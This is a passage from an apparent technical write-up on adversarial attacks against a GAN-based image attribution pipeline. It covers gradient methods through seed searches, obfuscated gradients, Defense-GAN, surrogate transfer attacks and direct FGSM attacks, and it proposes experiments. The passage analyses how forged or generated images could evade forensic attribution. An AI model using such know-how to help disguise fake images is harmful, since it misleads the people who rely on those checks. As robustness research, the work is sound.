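The awkward quantity is ∂s*/∂x, the response of the best seed to the image, which seems to require differentiating through the entire search. But the formula multiplies it by ∇ₛ d, and at a minimum ∇ₛ d is zero, because otherwise a small change to the seed would bring the copy closer. The second term disappears:

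∇V_g(x) = ∇ₓ d(g(s*), x)

So one can treat the seed as a constant. Economists call this result the envelope theorem. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, start from the same formula and study what happens when the minimum is approximate. They assume the function has smooth second derivatives and a single best s that moves smoothly with x.

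With the pipeline's feature distance, the gradient is

∇V_g(x) = J_f(x)ᵀ (f(x) − f(g(s*))) / ‖f(x) − f(g(s*))‖₂

where J_f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the feature extractor f. One backward pass through f computes this product, and FGSM gets its gradient from a classifier in the same way. The generator enters only through the finished copy. For the gradient of the margin, the attacker computes ∇V_g for the closest wrong generator and subtracts ∇V_g for the true one. The search remains the expensive part, since the attacker has to repeat it, or at least continue it from the last seed, whenever the image changes.

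GANs violate the assumption of a single best seed, because many different seeds produce nearly the same picture. This does little harm to the formula, which depends on the seed only through the copy. Nearly identical copies give nearly identical gradients as long as the distance is not close to zero.

### Two generators in a plane

Suppose images have only two pixel values and we measure Euclidean distance between them. Generator 1 makes the points on the horizontal axis, and generator 2 makes the points on the 45° line. Generator 1 reconstructs the image (1, 0) exactly, at a distance of 0. The closest reconstruction from generator 2 is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707, so the attribution margin is 0.707.

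With the copy held fixed, the squared distance to it has the gradient 2 · ((1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5)) = (1, −1). We can check this without the envelope theorem, because the squared distance from any point (x₁, x₂) to the 45° line is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, whose gradient at (1, 0) is also (1, −1). The best copy moves along the line as the image changes, but this does not affect the gradient.

A step against this gradient moves the image towards (0.5, 0.5), which amounts to blending it with the wrong generator's copy. After a step of length t, the image is t/√2 from the axis and 0.707 − t from the 45° line. These distances are equal at t = 0.414, and beyond that the pipeline attributes the image to generator 2. The shortest step to a tie ends on the line midway between the two generators, at 22.5°, and has length sin 22.5° = 0.383, so the gradient step is about 8% longer than necessary.

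It is longer because it ignores generator 1. At (1, 0) the distance to generator 1 is zero and has no gradient, because it rises whether the image moves up or down. Just above the axis its gradient is (0, 1), so the gradient of the margin is (0.707, −0.707) − (0, 1) = (0.707, −1.707). Stepping against this gradient follows the shortest route, which has length 0.383. Just below the axis, the margin's gradient is also valid but leads to the other midline, so the attack needs a change of 0.924, more than twice as large.

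### When the formula fails

The distance should rarely be exactly zero in the real pipeline, because its searches end at imperfect copies. But near zero, the gradient formula divides a small, noisy difference by its own length, which makes the gradient's direction unreliable. Squaring the distance removes the division, but the gradient then shrinks to zero as the distance does.

Stopping early is more common. The pipeline runs a fixed number of steps whether or not the search has converged, so ∇ₛ d isn't quite zero and neither is the discarded term. Ablin and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to the distance between the current seed and the best one. In the two-generator example, suppose the search for generator 2 starts at the origin and halves its remaining distance at every step. After three steps the copy is at (0.4375, 0.4375), and the gradient with the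 seed held fixed is (1.125, −0.875) instead of (1, −1). Its direction is off by about 7°, which an attacker could easily tolerate.

The most serious failure is a switch between local minima, which can make the reconstruction distance jump. A perfect search would prevent such jumps. If a change to the image moved its features by some amount, the distance to any given copy would change by at most that amount, and so would the smallest of those distances. The attribution margin is the difference between two such smallest distances, so it would fall by at most twice the movement. An attacker would therefore have to move the features by at least 14 to overturn a margin of 28.

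A real search has no such guarantee. A tiny change to the image can make it end in a different local minimum with a much worse copy. In the invented StyleGAN example, the reconstruction distance would jump from 41 to 87 if such a change diverted the one good search. The gradient doesn't reveal this jump in advance, because it describes only the minimum where the search ended. An attacker who follows gradients may miss such changes, although trying many small random ones could find some.

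### Differentiating through the search

An attacker who doesn't want to treat the seed as constant can unroll the search, that is, treat all of its steps as the layers of one very deep network. For plain gradient descent with step size η, the derivative of the seed passes from one step to the next as follows:

∂sₜ₊₁/∂x = (I − ηHₜ) ∂sₜ/∂x − ηCₜ

Hₜ contains the second derivatives of the distance with respect to the seed, and Cₜ contains the mixed second derivatives with respect to the seed and the image. Near a well-behaved minimum, the distance surface curves upwards, so multiplying by I − ηHₜ shrinks errors from earlier steps and the derivative converges to the correct value. Where the surface curves downwards, the multiplication enlarges the derivative accumulated so far, and many such steps can make it explode. A search from a random seed probably crosses some of these regions.

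Implicit differentiation uses only the end point, not the path to it. Since ∇ₛ d has to stay zero as x changes, ∂s*/∂x must satisfy a system of linear equations whose matrix is H. The pipeline's seeds have 512 numbers, so H is only 512×512 and the system is easy to solve. But if many seeds lead to the same picture, the distance hardly changes along some directions in seed space. H is then nearly singular, and small numerical errors can ruin the solution. Ablin and colleagues found that the implicit estimate became unstable for this reason on one of their four test problems.

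Their results for the three methods, near a well-behaved minimum and with e as the distance of the current seed from the best one, are roughly these:

| Method | Error in the gradient | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Seed held fixed | Proportional to e | The final seed |
| Unrolled search | Close to e² for gradient descent | Every step in memory, and typically 2–3 times the computation of the search |
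| Implicit differentiation | Proportional to e² | Second derivatives and a linear system |

Unrolling looks much better than holding the seed fixed, but the advantage can vanish once compute and memory are taken into account. In the two-generator example, unrolling three steps gives (1.016, −0.984), exactly the same result as running six steps with the seed held fixed. The six steps take no more compute than the three unrolled ones and need far less memory. Ablin and colleagues recommend holding the seed fixed whenever each step removes a constant fraction of the remaining error. Unrolling is worth the extra resources when the search converges more slowly. On a test problem with a fourth-power loss, the error after t steps fell like t^(−3/2) with the seed held fixed and like t^(−3) with unrolling.

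These rates hold for well-behaved problems. The search for a GAN seed is not convex, so they apply at best to the last stretch of a successful search. They also measure error against the gradient of the true minimum, but the pipeline returns the result of an unfinished search, and unrolling gives the exact gradient of that result. If the search stops far from any minimum, unrolling is the only one of the three methods that gives the gradient of what the pipeline computes.

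Memory is an obstacle because each step runs a generator of 1024×1024-pixel images. Some optimisers can run backwards to recompute earlier states instead of storing them. The adjoint method, which researchers used against diffusion-based detectors in 2026, also saves memory.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

A defence can defeat gradient attacks even though adversarial examples exist all around the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguished three ways in which this happens:

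- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defence may contain a non-differentiable operation or be numerically unstable. It may also be differentiable throughout and still have gradients that lead nowhere useful.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients appear when a defence runs a network repeatedly and feeds each result into the next round.

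Three features of the pipeline can make its gradients hard to use. Its final choice of a name has no useful gradient, but differentiating the margin avoids this problem. Its restarts are random, but averaging over starts reduces the effect of that randomness. Unrolling its search may make gradients vanish or explode, which can be avoided by holding the seed fixed.

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation to deal with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward direction and replaces the troublesome step with a differentiable approximation only when computing the gradient. For example, if a defence cleans an image before classifying it, and the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can compute the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and apply it to the original, as if cleaning had changed nothing.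 The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the approximation in the forward direction as well made the attack far weaker on one defence and useless on another.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses Athalye and colleagues attacked, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which blocks the gradient. Its developers reported that a model using it, without any training on adversarial examples, kept 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% at the same perturbation limit, ε = 0.031, by replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

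Holding the pipeline's seed fixed is a similar trick because it replaces the search with a constant on the backward pass, but at a true minimum this replacement is exact.

Even an exact gradient can be unreliable over larger changes to an image. Athalye and colleagues also examined a detector that measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. This measure is differentiable, but gradient attacks on it failed because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the image changes. They succeeded by ignoring the detector and making images that fooled the classifier with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The pipeline's nearest copy changes in much the same way, so an attacker would have to search for it again as the image changes.

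Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

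### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN is the closest of these defences to the attribution pipeline. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on clean images and, for every input x, search for the seed s that minimises ‖G(s) − x‖², the squared pixel distance between x and the output of the generator G. The search takes L steps of gradient descent from each of R random seeds, and the classifier receives the best copy instead of x. Samangouei et al. reason that the generator has learned to make clean images, so its copy should leave out most of an adversarial perturbation.

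The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). In the surrogate attack, the attacker starts with 150 images, adds synthetic ones, labels them by querying the target, trains a surrogate on them and runs FGSM on the surrogate. The table gives the accuracy of four MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.3, with 200 steps and ten starts. Cells with two figures give results for two different surrogates.

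| Classifier | No defence, surrogate FGSM | Defense-GAN, surrogate FGSM | Defense-GAN, white-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.4%, 54.3% | 93.1%, 91.4% | 98.8% |
| B | 28.2%, 21.3% | 90.6%, 88.4% | 95.6% |
| C | 66.5%, 80.5% | 93.6%, 92.2% | 98.9% |
| D | 46.4%, 39.3% | 92.7%, 91.6% | 98.0% |

Defense-GAN looks very robust against surrogate attacks on digits, but less so on clothing, where accuracy under the same attack was 21% to 51% without the defence and only 37% to 59% with it. Accuracy also depends a good deal on the attack budget ε. On another classifier, with 400 steps, Defense-GAN kept 88.4% accuracy on clothing at ε = 0.1 but only 51.3% at ε = 0.3, where even people find the pictures hard to recognise.

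The quality of the search mattered as much as the budget. With 100 steps on MNIST, increasing the number of starts from one to twenty raised accuracy under attack from 53% to 95%. More steps helped only up to a point. With ten starts, accuracy under attack fell from 93.3% at 400 steps to 90.8% at 1,600, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. Samangouei and colleagues think a long search begins to copy the adversarial noise too.

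The last column of the table is suspicious because white-box attackers know everything that surrogate attackers know and more, yet their images did less damage to all four classifiers. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign. Samangouei and colleagues had computed the white-box gradients by unrolling the search, and they saw the difficulty of doing so as a strength of the defence. As evidence, they cite classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM, which rose from 94.7% at 25 search steps to 98.8% at 200. But a short search also makes worse copies of clean images. On another of their classifiers, clean accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.6% over the same range, so better copies could explain most of the improvement under attack.

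Athalye and colleagues also noticed that the Carlini–Wagner attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the most vulnerable model and under 5% for the strongest, even though the attack had no limit on perturbation size. They concluded that unrolling had broken the gradients.

### The direct attacks on Defense-GAN

An attacker can't hold the seed fixed here, because Defense-GAN's classifier receives only the copy. With a fixed seed, the copy doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient is zero. The envelope theorem applies only when the search minimises the same function that the attacker wants to differentiate. Ablin and colleagues also treat the case where the two functions differ. The term with ∂s*/∂x then remains, and even unrolling and implicit differentiation lose their e² accuracy.

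Athalye and colleagues' first attack on Defense-GAN avoids the search by looking for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. It varies the seed to minimise

‖G(s) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(s))

where the first term keeps the result close to the original and the second, ℓ, is small when the classifier gets it wrong. Each step needs only one pass through the generator. The attack ran for 50,000 steps, took less than a minute per image and succeeded every time. The perturbations were on average 1.46 times as long as those needed against the undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the idea behind Defense-GAN offers no protection against it.

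The real Defense-GAN still resisted these images. Its search starts from random seeds and doesn't reliably recover the adversarial image, even though the generator can produce that image exactly. It ends at a slightly different copy, which the classifier often labels correctly.

Their second attack therefore targets the imperfect search. It runs the search normally but, on the backward pass, treats the search as if it had returned the image unchanged. This succeeded on 45% of MNIST images and lowered accuracy to 55%. The largest successful perturbation had an ℓ2 length of about 4, judging by how the paper scales its other figures, while an FGSM step at ε = 0.3 can reach 8.4 on these images. The comparison is loose because the classifiers differed, but the direct attack did far more damage than any surrogate attack in the table, apparently with smaller changes.

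The attack is only a partial break. Athalye and colleagues tested it only on MNIST, because Defense-GAN's developers had not claimed that the defence works on CIFAR-10. The 55% is an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack might succeed on more images. The defence's remaining robustness seems to come from errors in its search, so the better search its developers recommend could reduce it.

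### Using the distance or the copy

Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, set out to build a search that attackers could not get around in this way. Before classifying an image, their defence turns it into an adversarial example against a second, fixed model, using a large budget and a random start. The classifier sees only the altered image and is trained on images altered the same way. Replacing the non-differentiable parts of each step with smooth approximations worked as an attack when the search had at most two steps. With more than four, the approximation errors accumulated and, in their own tests, the attack found almost nothing.

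They also tried to measure the gradient directly, by changing a pixel slightly and running the search again. With changes below about 0.00001, the result didn't change because the search returned to the same local minimum. With larger changes, the search sometimes landed in a different minimum, and the gradient estimate fluctuated wildly.

The attribution pipeline is easier to differentiate than either of these defences because it uses the distance between the image and the copy that the search found, not the copy itself. Even if the search returns the same copy after a small change to the image, that distance changes at a rate the attacker can compute.

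Failed searches also affect the two systems differently. In Defense-GAN, a search that misses the best copy can lead to the right answer, as it did in the first attack. In the pipeline, a failed search on the true generator counts against the right answer, so an attacker would benefit from causing one.

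## Why did the perturbations lose their effect?

The perturbations that Zhang and colleagues made on their surrogate classifier most likely failed against the pipeline because they altered fine traces that the surrogate relied on but the pipeline hardly measured. In their experiment, C&W images reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 0% but lowered the pipeline's by only 1.7%. Several other explanations also fit these figures, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish between them. The "non-differentiable optimizer" can't fully explain the failure, because an attack built on a surrogate doesn't need the pipeline's gradient.

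### Surrogate attacks on targets without gradients

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than some threshold. Its answer jumps at the thresholds and stays constant in between, so it has no useful gradient. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, made adversarial examples on one kind and tested them on the others. A decision tree still misclassified 87.42% of the examples made on logistic regression, a simple model that does have gradients.

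Nearest-neighbour classifiers label an input by finding the most similar examples in their training data. They have no useful gradient either, and the pipeline also decides by finding the closest match. Papernot and colleagues found these classifiers fairly resilient to adversarial examples made on other kinds of model, and suggest that non-differentiability may explain why adversarial examples made on one tree or nearest-neighbour model transferred less well to another of the same kind.

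But a missing gradient was a poor predictor of resistance in their comparison. The most resilient target was a deep neural network, which is differentiable. It misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on the model used to craft them, while the decision tree, which is not differentiable, misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) tests the same kind of indirect attack on random forests, which are collections of decision trees. On handwritten 8s and 9s, small perturbations made on most other models fooled the forests. One tree tested whether one pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On Android malware, where the attack could alter only a few of an app's features, the forests were much harder to fool because the changes rarely affected enough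 of the trees. The forests had no gradients in either experiment, so the results differed because the digit attack changed almost every value that a tree might test, while the malware attack changed very few.

Surrogates can even help against obfuscated gradients. Demontis and colleagues note that an attack on a smooth surrogate sometimes does more damage than a white-box attack on the target, because it is less likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum. So if the pipeline's gradients had merely been obfuscated, a surrogate would have been a sensible workaround.

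### Gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues derived a condition for small perturbations to transfer. Let ℓ be the target's loss on an image and ∇ℓ its gradient with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about δ·∇ℓ. An attacker who knows only the surrogate and has an ℓ2 budget of ε moves the image by ε along the surrogate's gradient. This raises the target's loss by

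Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With the target's own gradient, the attacker would gain ε · ‖∇ℓ‖. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. In their tests on digits, pairs of classifiers with better-aligned gradients also had a higher ratio of transferred to white-box errors.

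For the pipeline, the attribution margin M takes the place of the loss, and the attacker wants to lower it. To first order, attribution fails when

ε · ‖∇M‖ · cos θ > M

Here ε is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, and θ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction in which M falls fastest. A perturbation is unlikely to align with that direction by chance, because two random directions in the three-million-dimensional space of images typically have a cosine of about 0.0006.

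Anyone who can run the pipeline can measure the alignment, but an outside attacker can't. After the nine searches for an image, computing ∇M takes little computation if the seeds are held fixed. A sample of 100 images would need 900 searches, compared with 54,000 in Zhang and colleagues' main test. The result would be reliable only for small perturbations, because the formula assumes that the gradients stay constant as the image is perturbed.

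### A trace that only the surrogate uses

The earlier example with two generators in a plane can illustrate poor alignment. Suppose each image has a third coordinate, a faint trace of its generator, that equals 0 for generator 1 and 0.1 for generator 2. Generator 1 now makes the points (a, 0, 0) and generator 2 the points (b, b, 0.1). The surrogate uses only the trace and outputs "generator 2" if it exceeds 0.05. The pipeline compares distances in all three coordinates. Both systems attribute every unaltered image correctly.

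The attacker starts with the image (1, 0, 0) from generator 1 and raises the trace.

| Image | Surrogate's answer | Squared distance to generator 1 | Squared distance to generator 2 | Pipeline's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Generator 1 | 0 | 0.51 | Generator 1 |
| (1, 0, 0.06) | Generator 2 | 0.0036 | 0.5016 | Generator 1 |
| (1, 0, 2.55) | Generator 2 | 6.5025 | 6.5025 | Tie |

Raising the trace to 0.06 flips the surrogate's prediction but barely affects the pipeline. To fool the pipeline this way, the attacker would have to raise the trace above 2.55, about fifty times as far as the surrogate requires. A direct attack could instead change the first two coordinates, where a change of about 0.39 is enough.

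The surrogate's gradient points along the third axis. The gap between the two squared distances falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1, 0.2), so the cosine between the two directions is 0.14. Zhang and colleagues' surrogate was right on over 99.8% of its clean test images and the pipeline on 97.62%, but we can't tell from these accuracies whether the two systems used the same evidence.

### Which feature changes matter

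The real pipeline compares features, and there is a simple formula for the feature changes that can overturn its decision. Let c₁ be the features of the true generator's copy, c₂ those of the closest wrong generator's copy, and D₁ and D₂ their distances from the features of the unaltered image. Suppose a perturbation changes the image's features by u. If the copies stay the same, the gap between the squared distances becomes

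D₂² − D₁² − 2u·(c₂ − c₁)

Attribution fails when u·(c₂ − c₁) exceeds half the original gap. Only the part of u that points from the true generator's copy towards the wrong generator's copy has any effect. In the three-coordinate example, u is (0, 0, 0.06) and c₂ − c₁ is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.1), so the gap shrinks by 2 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.012, from 0.51 to 0.498.

A perturbation can therefore fail because it barely changes the features, changes them a lot in an irrelevant direction, or moves them in the right direction but not far enough. To find out which happened, Zhang and colleagues could measure the length of u and the product u·(c₂ − c₁) for each altered image. They already have the copies, so this takes one pass through the feature extractor and no new search. These measurements can't replace running the full pipeline, which searches again for each altered image and may find different copies.

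### Fine pixel traces

If the surrogate relied on fine pixel patterns, its perturbations may have barely changed the pipeline's features. Generators leave such patterns in their images, and an ordinary convolutional classifier can easily learn them. But the pipeline compares features of a shrunken image. This explanation assumes that the surrogate received the images at or near full size.

The closest evidence comes from *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024), which tested attacks on eight detectors that separate generated images from photographs. Four were convolutional networks, and three of these kept the full resolution in their first layer. Perturbations transferred very well among those three, although one had a quite different architecture from the other two. They did not transfer well to the fourth,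 which reduced the resolution in its first layer but was otherwise identical to one of the three. Perturbations made on the fourth detector also had more of their energy at low frequencies, which De Rosa and colleagues attribute to the early loss of resolution.

The other four detectors used CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) presents evidence that CLIP's features are largely independent of low-level forensic traces. Transfer rates between the convolutional and CLIP detectors stayed below 46% at ε = 8 (out of 255) and below 64% at ε = 16, although the same attacks succeeded on every image in the white-box setting.

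De Rosa and colleagues also filtered high frequencies out of images. A CLIP detector did best with everything above 0.2 removed, whereas a comparable convolutional detector relied heavily on the band between 0.2 and 0.3. If these figures are in cycles per pixel, as is usual, reducing an image from 1024 to 299 pixels removes that band, because the smaller image can't represent anything above 0.146 on the original image's scale.

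Shrinking an image doesn't necessarily remove a perturbation. Plain bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from its four nearest neighbours in the old image. At this reduction it ignores about two thirds of the original pixels, but noise in the remaining pixels keeps about two thirds of its strength. If the software smooths the image before shrinking it, the noise keeps only about a fifth of its strength. Both estimates of noise strength assume that the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel. The pipeline's protection from shrinking may therefore depend on a software setting. The features may also respond to any remaining fine detail, because they come from an early layer of a convolutional network, not from CLIP.

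*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks in which the surrogate uses the same features as the target. The target detectors consist of a large, frozen pretrained network and a small classifier on top. The attacker knows the frozen network but not the classifier. The attacker trains a new small layer on the frozen network's output, then alters the image over 14 steps, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. This is partly a direct attack, because it uses the target's own feature extractor.

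| Target's frozen network | Surrogate on the same network | Surrogate on a different network | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 31% to about 56% | 100% |
| Swin | 99% | 28% to about 56% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 56% | 8% to 10% | 62% |

Sharing the feature extractor recovered nearly all of the white-box attack's success, even on DINOv2, which was the most resistant to every attack. But access to the features wasn't enough. An older attack pushed the same features away from their original values without learning which direction mattered to a detector, and it succeeded on only 50%, 51% and 28% of images. The pipeline should behave similarly, since its decision also depends on the direction of the feature change.

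One could test the fine-trace explanation by training three surrogates for the pipeline: one on full-size images, one on images shrunk to 299×299, and one on the features that the pipeline compares. The attack and the perturbation size would stay the same. If transfer rises with the second surrogate, shrinking was protecting the pipeline, and if it rises only with the third, the choice of features was protecting it. An attacker can also keep the full-size surrogate and add random resizing to the attack. Gu and colleagues describe a variant of the diverse-inputs method that restores the image to its original size after each resize.

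Another option is adversarial training, which trains the surrogate on adversarial examples and so should make it rely less on fragile traces. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared adversarially trained surrogates with ordinary ones on ImageNet at ε = 16. Target models kept 33% to 48% accuracy on adversarial images made with ordinary surrogates and 13% to 27% on those made with adversarially trained ones. The paper did not test forensic systems. If adversarial training made a generator classifier much less accurate on clean images, that would suggest the classifier had relied on fragile traces.

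### Changes that no generator can copy

A perturbation may also change the features a lot without favouring any generator. If no candidate generator can reproduce the change, every reconstruction distance rises and the ranking of the generators may stay the same.

Suppose the images in the example have a fourth coordinate that is 0 for both generators. Changing it by w adds w² to both squared distances. At w = 1, the distances are 1 and 1.23, so the margin has fallen from 0.71 to 0.23. However, no value of w can make the margin negative, so a shrinking margin doesn't always mean that an attack is making progress.

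The pipeline's response to Gaussian noise fits this explanation fairly well. No face generator makes noisy pictures, but the pipeline still attributed about 88% of the noisy images correctly. The results for mirrored faces fit less well. The generators had trouble reproducing these too, but StyleGAN had the most trouble, and errors rose to 25.3%. So a change that no generator can copy doesn't always raise the distances equally.

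Zhang and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why small direct attacks on the pipeline are difficult. They don't propose them to explain the failed transfer, but both could apply to it. One is that a generator maps a small seed space to a large image space, which changes the attacker's optimisation problem. The pipeline compares 352,800 features, but the seed has only 512 numbers, so at any point a generator's outputs can move in at most 512 directions. On average, only about 0.15% of a random feature change's squared length lies in those directions, so the copies can barely reproduce it. Put this way, the hypothesis is nearly the same as the idea that no generator can copy the change. It doesn't rule out a well-aimed attack, since even the shortest attack in the two-generator example is mostly a change that generator 1 can't copy.

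Their other hypothesis is that the ℓ2 distance averages out some of the perturbation. Strictly speaking, the distance adds up squared changes, so small changes accumulate. A change of 0.1 in each of the 352,800 features moves the image by 59, which is more than the true generator's distance of 41 in the invented StyleGAN example. But something like averaging happens in the product u·(c₂ − c₁), where positive and negative contributions cancel unless someone has chosen their signs to agree.

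With the invented distances of 41 and 69, the copies are about 80 apart if the two reconstruction errors are at right angles. An attacker then has to move the features by 19 if the change is directly towards the wrong copy, but typically by more than 11,000 if it is in a random direction. Perturbations made on a surrogate aren't random, so the real difference is surely smaller. But this suggests that both hypotheses better explain why transferred perturbations fail than why direct attacks are hard, since a direct attacker can choose the direction.

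Three measurements would help to separate these ideas:

- **All the reconstruction distances, before and after the attack.** If no generator can copy the change, the squared distances should all rise by similar amounts. If the surrogate used fine traces that the pipeline doesn't measure, they should hardly rise at all.
- **Attribution without a new search.** One could compare each altered image with the copies found for the unaltered one. If this resists the perturbations just as well, neither the search nor the generator's mapping from few to many dimensions is needed to explain the result.
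- **A different distance.** One could rank the same copies by the largest difference in any single feature, which leaves no room for averaging. If averaging protected the pipeline, the same altered images should now cause many more errors, over and above any new errors on clean images.

### Stopping at the surrogate's boundary

C&W stops just past the surrogate's boundary, which may be too soon to affect the pipeline. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) show how large this effect can be in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*. They attacked networks that detect whether a photograph has been resized or smoothed with a median filter. They used an iterative version of FGSM that stops as soon as the source network's classification changes, and searched for the attack strength that caused the least distortion. The average change was about 0.26 brightness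 levels with a fine search and about 2.5 with a search ten times coarser. Both versions fooled the source network on every attacked image.

Barni and colleagues tested these images on a network that had the same architecture but was trained on different photographs. The coarser search raised the transfer rate from 5% to 69% for resizing and from 4% to 85% for median filtering. The perturbations were still fairly small, although the larger ones could leave visible artefacts in smooth areas.

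This can explain part of the C&W result, but not why FGSM images made on the same surrogate also did limited damage. FGSM doesn't stop at the boundary, yet even at large ε, Zhang and colleagues' FGSM images lowered the pipeline's accuracy by less than 15%. The simplest test is to multiply each C&W perturbation by 1.5, 2, 4 and so on, and rerun the pipeline. A factor of 1.43 was enough to fool the second model in the earlier two-pixel example, where the two models used similar evidence, but the three-coordinate example requires a factor of about fifty. Random noise of the same length should serve as a control, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt the pipeline.

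Rounding could also erase very small perturbations. Barni and colleagues point out that attacks produce fractional pixel values, which most applications round to whole brightness levels before analysing the image. Carlini and Wagner's average change on Inception-v3 was about a sixth of a level, and rounding would erase most of it. If Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images as ordinary image files, they could check for this by running the surrogate again on those files.

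### Transfer between ordinary forensic networks

The pipeline's use of reconstruction might have nothing to do with the result. Perturbations often fail to transfer between ordinary forensic networks too. Barni and colleagues cite an earlier test on networks that identify camera models, in which at most 40% of attacks transferred, and often far fewer. Their own results varied enormously, even with the larger perturbations:

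| Task | Source network | Target network | Images that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Trained on RAISE photographs | Same architecture, trained on VISION photographs | 69% |
| Resizing | Trained on VISION photographs | Same architecture, trained on RAISE photographs | 0.2% |
| Median filtering | Trained on RAISE photographs | Same architecture, trained on VISION photographs | 85% |
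| Median filtering | Trained on RAISE photographs | Deeper architecture, same photographs | 82.5% |

The first two rows involve the same pair of networks and perturbations of the same average size, but most attacks transferred in one direction and almost none did in the other. Barni and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may influence which features a network learns. In the median-filter test, transfer to a deeper network worked about as well as transfer between training sets. They think this is because median filtering is easy to detect, so both networks probably learned similar features.

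Musso and colleagues also found that training data matter. Their success rate fell from 100% to 70% when they trained the surrogate on different images and without the target's data augmentation, even though both models used CLIP. Zhang and colleagues' surrogate was instead handicapped by sharing none of the pipeline's components, although it learned from images made by the same three generators.

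Adversarial examples can transfer well to other forensic systems. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Carlini and Farid used a surrogate to reduce a detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real image. Guessing gives 0.5, so after the attack the detector usually found the real image more suspicious. De Rosa and colleagues cite this as an attack with partial knowledge of the detector, and consider transfer much harder when the surrogate's architecture or training is very different from the detector's. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024), Mavali, Ricker and colleagues also fooled a commercial detector.

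Given this range, the failure of one surrogate's adversarial examples against one target is little evidence about the target's design. Zhang and colleagues' experiment needs a second ordinary classifier as a control. It would perform the same task as the surrogate but have a different architecture and different training images, and it would receive the same altered images as the pipeline. If this classifier also kept nearly all its accuracy, nothing special about reconstruction would be needed to explain the result. If its accuracy collapsed like the surrogate's, the pipeline's resistance would have to come from some difference between it and both classifiers.

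## What happens when the pipeline is attacked directly?

The pipeline makes many more mistakes under direct attack, and stronger attacks than the published ones are probably possible. One FGSM step on the image, computed with the pipeline's own feature extractor, raised the error rate from about 2% to 27%, and a larger step raised it to 47%. Neither FGSM nor an adapted C&W attack took account of which generator's copy was closest, and an attack that did might need much smaller changes to the image.

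### Changing the seed

Zhang and colleagues first attacked the seed. The attacker joins a generator and the feature extractor into one network, then uses FGSM to change each number in the seed by at most ε, moving the new picture's features away from the original's. The attacker hopes that the search will have trouble reproducing the new picture.

Attacking the pipeline directly had little effect on attribution, and a stronger optimiser in the style of C&W didn't help. But the person in the picture changes markedly across the published examples, which run from ε = 0.0169 to ε = 0.196. A typical seed of 512 Gaussian numbers has a length of about 22.6, and changing every number by 0.196 moves the seed by 4.4, about a fifth of its length.

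The weak result is unsurprising, because the attack can work only by making the search fail. The new picture is still an exact output of the same generator, so a perfect search would reproduce it at a distance of zero and attribute it to the right model.

An attacker who will accept a different face can more simply generate new images until one evades the pipeline. The pipeline got 6% of untouched StyleGAN images wrong, so about one in seventeen new images should evade it without any perturbation. Finding one takes about 150 reconstructions on average, although a second run with new random starts might attribute the same image correctly.

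### Changing the image

The second attack alters the finished image instead of the seed. Zhang and colleagues expected this to be easier, because the gradient only has to pass through the feature extractor. The attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes d(x, x + δ) large, so the altered image's features lie far from the original's.

They report the damage to the picture as structural similarity (SSIM), a score that equals 1 for identical images. SSIM compares two images window by window:

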